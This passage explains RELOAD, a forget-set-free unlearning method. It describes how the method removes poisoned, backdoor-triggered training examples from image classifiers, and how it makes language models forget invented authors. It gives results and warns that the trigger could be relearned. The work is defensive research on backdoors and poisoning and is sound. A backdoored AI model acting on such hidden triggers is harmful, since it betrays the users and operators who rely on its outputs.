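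Newatia, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, report better results when only a little of the corruption is known. Their method, RELOAD, stores the gradient of the total loss at the end of training. A total loss is a sum over examples, so subtraction gives the part that comes from the examples to be removed:

gradient of removed examples = stored gradient − gradient of remaining examples

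RELOAD lets a company delete bad examples immediately and still unlearn them later, provided it has stored one number for every weight. The method uses these numbers to adjust the weights once so that the model fits the removed examples less closely. It then resets the weights that seem most closely fitted to those examples to random values, and trains the network on the remaining data until its performance recovers.

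Newatia and colleagues repeated the trigger test on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisoned images. RELOAD restored high accuracy on triggered images when only 10 of the poisoned images had been identified, while the other methods often did poorly with so few. On CIFAR-100, Bad Teacher did better than RELOAD but needed much more computation. RELOAD also removed knowledge of a few invented authors from language models, taking less than 8 minutes for a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing 5% or 10% of the authors succeeded too, but left the model less useful in general.

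RELOAD's success with 10 identified images is surprising, because its last step trains on data that still contains the other 90. If that training ran longer, or if the company later used the same archive for another update, the network might relearn the trigger. Engineers who know what the trigger looks like can check for this by testing the model on triggered images after every update.
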